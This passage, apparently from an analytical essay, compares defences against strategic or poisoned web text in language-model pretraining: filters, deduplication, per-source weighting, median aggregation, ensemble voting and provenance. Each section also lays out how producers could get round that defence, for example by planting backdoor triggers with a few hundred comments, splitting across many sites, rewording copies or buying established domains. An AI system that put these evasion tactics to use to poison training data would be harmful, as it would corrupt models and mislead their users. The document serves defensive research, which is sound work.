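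Few developers yet have enough computing power to drop the filters without getting a worse model. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will start to outperform text filtered by a standard set of rules at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs.

The experiments also don't settle the strategic case, because nobody designed the junk to mislead. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can distinguish kinds of documents and keep what it learns from each separate. This would explain why shuffled documents did not help the model predict the first token of a text, when nothing yet shows whether the words are in order. A false comparison of hearing aids that reads like a careful review gives the model no such cue. The researchers acknowledge this exception, and expect that a model would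 learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough documents contained that claim.

They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for documents related to exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and had a language model classify each document. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. But these questions have settled answers that few companies have reason to dispute, so the balance could be very different for a little-known product.

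An appendix to the paper gives a simple model of when filtering helps. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability P, the share of relevant training text that supports it. If a filter passes wrong text at ρ times the rate at which it passes right text, the probability becomes

P / (P + (1 − P)·ρ).

The filter therefore helps only if ρ is below 1. Dolma 3's filters have pass rates of 5.5% with placed comments and 7.2% with the original ones, so ρ is 0.76 if the placed text is wrong and the original text is right. The filter would then raise a probability of 50% to 57%. But if a hearing-aid maker has polished its pages until they pass twice as often as honest ones, the filter lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, and the developer would do better without it.

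Without filters, producers would stop polishing their text and publish more of it. This would hardly change the balance on a subject that many people write about, because most of the competing text would return to the corpus too. But a backdoor trigger has no competing text, and an attacker would need to post only about 350 comments, instead of 6,300, to get 250 into the corpus.

### Discounting copies and large sources

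Even after a developer removes duplicate documents, many passages still appear in several different documents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, describe a rule from the Chinese company Tencent that keeps a smaller fraction of the copies as a passage becomes more common. It splits documents into short chunks, counts each chunk across the whole corpus, and decides how many copies to keep from the count and the chunk's length. The researchers base the effect of the count on the curve

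copies kept = C · (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1),

where C is the number of copies and N sets how lenient the rule is. The table uses N = 100 and ignores length.

| Copies published | Copies kept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 37 |
| 300 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

Someone who pastes the same paragraph everywhere benefits from extra copies up to about 100, after which more copies reduce the benefit. The rule seems to have little downside for the developer, since models trained on the resulting data had the best overall results of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared. However, it matches only chunks that are identical apart from details such as numbers, so a producer can avoid it by rewording each copy. A company could also use the rule to remove a rival's passage from the training data by republishing it a thousand times, unless the developer always keeps at least one copy.

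Some developers give copied text extra weight. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates, then repeats it in training up to 10 times, depending on the size of the group. The number of repeats is based on how often documents from groups of each size passed the filters. Unique documents and the most heavily copied ones passed least often, so moderately copied ones get the extra weight. The method clearly improved the models, perhaps because people tend to copy text they find useful. But a producer could raise a page's weight by publishing a moderate number of near-copies. *SoftDedup* (2024) instead lowers the weight of text that is common in the corpus, without deleting it. That could limit the influence of a repetitive campaign, but it could also penalise honest pages that state well-known facts.

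Reworded pages may get past all of these rules, so a developer might limit each source instead. Suppose that a source with x documents gets a weight of x^r, where r is between 0 and 1. In the earlier contest for a share of the text, n identical producers would then spend a total of

r · V(n − 1)/n,

so spending falls in proportion to r. Two producers competing for a subject worth 100 spend 25 in total if r is 0.5, compared with 50 if every document counts equally. The rule also protects honest writers. Against 20 honest sites with one page each, a producer with a single site would publish about four documents and get 9% of the total weight, down from 55%.

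A producer can recover the lost weight by splitting, which means posing as many sources. If it divides x documents equally among k sites, their combined weight is

k · (x/k)^r = k^(1−r) · x^r.

When r is 0.5, 16 documents have a total weight of 4 if they are all on one site, 8 if they are split evenly across four sites, and 16 if each is on its own site. The Pravda network has about 150 sites. If they were equal in size, together they would have about 12 times the weight of a single site with the same articles.

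The rule therefore works only as well as the developer can tell whether two sites have the same owner. If the hearing-aid maker can set up sites for free, it gives every document its own site and gets back to 55%. If a site that passes for independent costs as much as three documents, the maker's best choice is two sites with three documents each, which gives it 15%.

No weighting formula avoids this problem. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) considers how to divide a reward among Bitcoin miners, who can open as many accounts as they like. It proves that paying in proportion to work done is the only rule that pays out the whole reward, treats all accounts alike, and gives no advantage to miners who split into several accounts or merge into one. Paying by the square root of the work, for example, rewards splitting, and paying by its square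 rewards merging. The theorem is about mining, but a corpus also has a fixed total weight to divide. A developer that can't identify owners would have to weight each source in proportion to its number of documents, or else reward splitting or merging.

Limits per source also reduce the weight of good text. With r at 0.5, a medical encyclopedia with 10,000 careful pages would count only as much as 100 one-page sites. The limits also do little about comments, because one person's comments on a thousand other people's sites count as text from a thousand sources.

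### Taking a median of the sources

Robust aggregation methods, such as taking the median, combine contributions so that a few extreme ones can't dominate. Suppose four independent sources rate a hearing aid at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and its maker rates it at 1.0. The mean is 0.44 and the median is 0.3. If the maker raised its rating to 100, the mean would jump to 20.24, but the median would stay at 0.3.

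When only one number has to be settled and the number of sources is odd, the median also gives sources no reason to lie. A source that wants a higher result is already above the median, so exaggerating won't change the result, and reporting a value below the median can only lower it.

This protection disappears if the producer can create enough sources. With three false sources at 1.0, the median rises only to 0.4, but with five it jumps to 1.0. Honest sources therefore need a majority on each subject, not just in the corpus as a whole. The next table compares the two rules in the earlier contest with V = 100 and c = 1, assuming that the producer can present every document as a separate source and that all the honest sources disagree with the producer.

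| Honest sources | Influence when it follows the share of text | Net gain | Influence under a median | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 30.6 | 100% | 79 |
| 50 | 29% | 8.6 | 100% | 49 |
| 80 | 11% | 1.1 | 100% | 19 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

With a median, a producer who has one more source than the honest side controls the result completely. A median works well when sources are hard to fake, but when they are easy to fake, it gives a determined producer more control than a simple average would.

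Researchers extend robust aggregation from single ratings to language models by applying it during training. Each participant calculates how its own data would change the model's weights, and a central server combines these updates. The worst kind of participant, called Byzantine, can send any update. A data poisoner can only supply misleading data, but *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can do equal harm in one setting. In that setting, each user trains a personal model and contributes to a shared one, the server knows which user supplied which data, and the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). An attacker can then use false data to reproduce any converging sequence of false updates.

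This means that defences against false updates are not excessive for an attacker who only publishes text. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, reached the same conclusion under weaker conditions on the loss. They proved that a defence built for Byzantine participants leaves an error as small, up to a constant factor, as any similar method could achieve against data poisoning alone. The error is proportional to

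(f/n) · ζ²,

where f/n is the share of corrupted sources, which must be less than half, and ζ measures how much the honest sources' updates differ from one another. Doubling these differences therefore does as much damage as quadrupling the number of corrupted sources. Honest web pages differ enormously in subject, style and opinion, so ζ would be large in pretraining.

With more than one dimension, there is also no perfect replacement for the median. The usual choice is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the participants' proposals. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, explain that a minority of participants can't move it wherever they like, but an individual can still gain by misreporting. In a simple example, a participant who reports honestly ends up about 15% further from the result it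 wants than if it had lied. They prove that this advantage has no general limit, but that it is limited when there are many participants whose opinions are drawn independently from a smooth distribution. The best lie is to exaggerate one's position on whatever divides the participants most, and if everyone did that, the result would reflect little except that dispute.

The number of parameters in a large model adds to the difficulty. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) calculate that, for a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious source in a thousand, no method can guarantee a squared error much below a million. An error of that size is only about 0.1% of the distance between honest sources, which the calculation assumes are very far apart. However, the bound doesn't determine where the error falls, so it could fall mainly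 on one subject.

Two practical problems seem more serious. First, pretraining normally calculates one combined update from a batch of mixed documents, so the developer would have to calculate separate updates for an enormous number of sources. Second, most sources have very little text. The sampling error in a source's update grows with √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m the number of examples, so small honest sources would look like outliers. A rule that discards outliers could remove the only good page on a rare disease. The 2022 paper on poisoning and Byzantine attacks warns that such a rule could also silence minority views.

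### Voting among separately trained models

Another defence limits how many models a document can reach. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described it for image classifiers.

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k groups, based only on the example's own content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

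An added or deleted example affects only one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose that 400 of 500 models choose one answer and 100 choose another. Each changed vote narrows the gap of 300 by at most 2, so 149 additions can't reverse the result. This certified bound holds whatever the additions contain. The developer doesn't need to recognise strategic text or start with clean data.

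The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples for pictures of handwritten digits, but against only nine for CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to language models that choose which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a small Olmo model on each, then used the copies as an ensemble. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool call. The ensemble was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. Answering took 150 seconds on a single processor, up from 0.3 seconds,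 though running the 500 models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

Free text is harder to certify than a choice of tool, because changing one token affects everything after it. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences. With plain voting, they could guarantee about the first six tokens of an answer if one training example was changed, but half a token or less, on average, if nine were changed. Voting did much better against a real attack that altered 10% of the data. Where a single model was most vulnerable, voting cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 6%.

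These guarantees cover fine-tuning and preference data, and all the models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model. If strategic text had already influenced that model, every model in the ensemble would share the influence. A guarantee for pretraining would require separate pretraining runs. Certifying even a unanimous answer against 250 documents takes at least 501 models. If the developer divided Dolma 3's final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens among them, each would get about 12 billion tokens. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with about 600 million parameters. Training them all need not take more computing power than training one large model, but the developer would have 501 small models and would need to run all of them for every answer.

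The method is also weakest on subjects with little text. If 20 honest pages about a hearing aid are split among 501 groups, at least 481 of the models train on none of them. A maker who adds 250 pages would reach about 197 models. Too few models would have trained on honest pages for their votes to produce a useful certificate, although the guarantee might still hold for well-covered subjects.

A developer could instead put all the documents from one source into the same group. A maker with one site could then change only one vote, however much it published. But it could respond by splitting its documents across many sites, and 150 sites could change up to 150 votes.

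### Using where text came from

Most of these rules would work better if the developer knew who had written each passage. Graf and colleagues propose three possible defences that use a text's origin, or provenance, but they did not test them.

A developer could separate comments from the rest of a page, so that they no longer pass a quality filter because of the article above them. It could then remove the comments or hold them to a stricter standard. Removing them all would keep strategic text in comments out of the training data, but it would also discard answers from patients, engineers and hobbyists who write only on forums. A producer shut out of comment sections could move to its own sites or pay for sponsored articles.

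A narrower rule would give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By Graf and colleagues' counts, it would affect less than 1% of web pages, so the developer would give up little data. But accounts are often free, so the rule would mainly slow down automated posting.

The third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Dolma 3 does nearly the reverse, since it keeps the latest version of each group of near-identical pages, including any new comments. A developer could instead accept a comment only after it had appeared in two snapshots several months apart. This delay would exclude spam that moderators soon delete and malicious Wikipedia edits that editors soon undo. However, the model would also learn about recent events later. A patient producer can post earlier, so the delay helps only on sites where somebody checks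 what visitors write.

Developers could also weight each source by its record, such as its age, its corrections or how often independent checks have found it accurate. This makes splitting harder, because every false source would need a record of its own. Producers could respond by buying established sites, as Carlini and colleagues could have bought the expired domains that some image datasets relied on. They could also publish accurate pages for years and introduce false claims only when a subject became valuable.

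A record based on age or size would favour state newspapers, which have long histories and stable owners, over a new blog by a good researcher. Writers in languages with few established outlets would also be at a disadvantage, and Graf and colleagues point out that strategic text can more easily saturate those languages. Measuring accuracy directly would be fairer but takes far more work. The study of which news sites block AI crawlers had ratings for about 4,000 sites, a tiny part of the web. A developer that chose the raters would also gain considerable power over whose claims future models learn.

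The strictest rule would admit only text with a verified author. The 2022 paper on poisoning and Byzantine attacks argues that safe training may require data with a cryptographic signature, which proves that the data came from a known source. It adds that even genuine users have reasons to promote their own views, so a signature does not show that a claim is true. The developer would also have much less text. In their paper on the safety of large models, El-Mhamdi and colleagues put English Wikipedia at about 4 billion words and estimate that a billion people writing one page a day each would produce 10^15 words in a decade.

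| Rule | What it blocks | What it assumes | How producers could respond | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Polishing text to pass a filter | The model can distinguish bad text from good | Publish more, in the style of good text | Far more computing power, and cheaper backdoors |
| Discounts for copies and large sources | Repetition, and flooding from one site | The developer can recognise reworded text and common ownership | Reword pages and split into many sites | Less weight for large, reliable sources |
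| Robust aggregation | Extreme contributions from a minority | Honest sources are the majority on each subject | Create enough sources to become the majority | Separate updates for every source, and loss of unusual but correct text |
| Voting among separate models | Any change that affects too few models | Each document or source reaches only one model | Publish enough documents or sites to change the vote | Many weaker models, all of which must run for each answer |
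| Provenance | Anonymous comments and sources without a record | Past behaviour and ownership predict reliability | Buy established sites or build a record first | Checking sources, slower updates, and loss of new or little-known writers |
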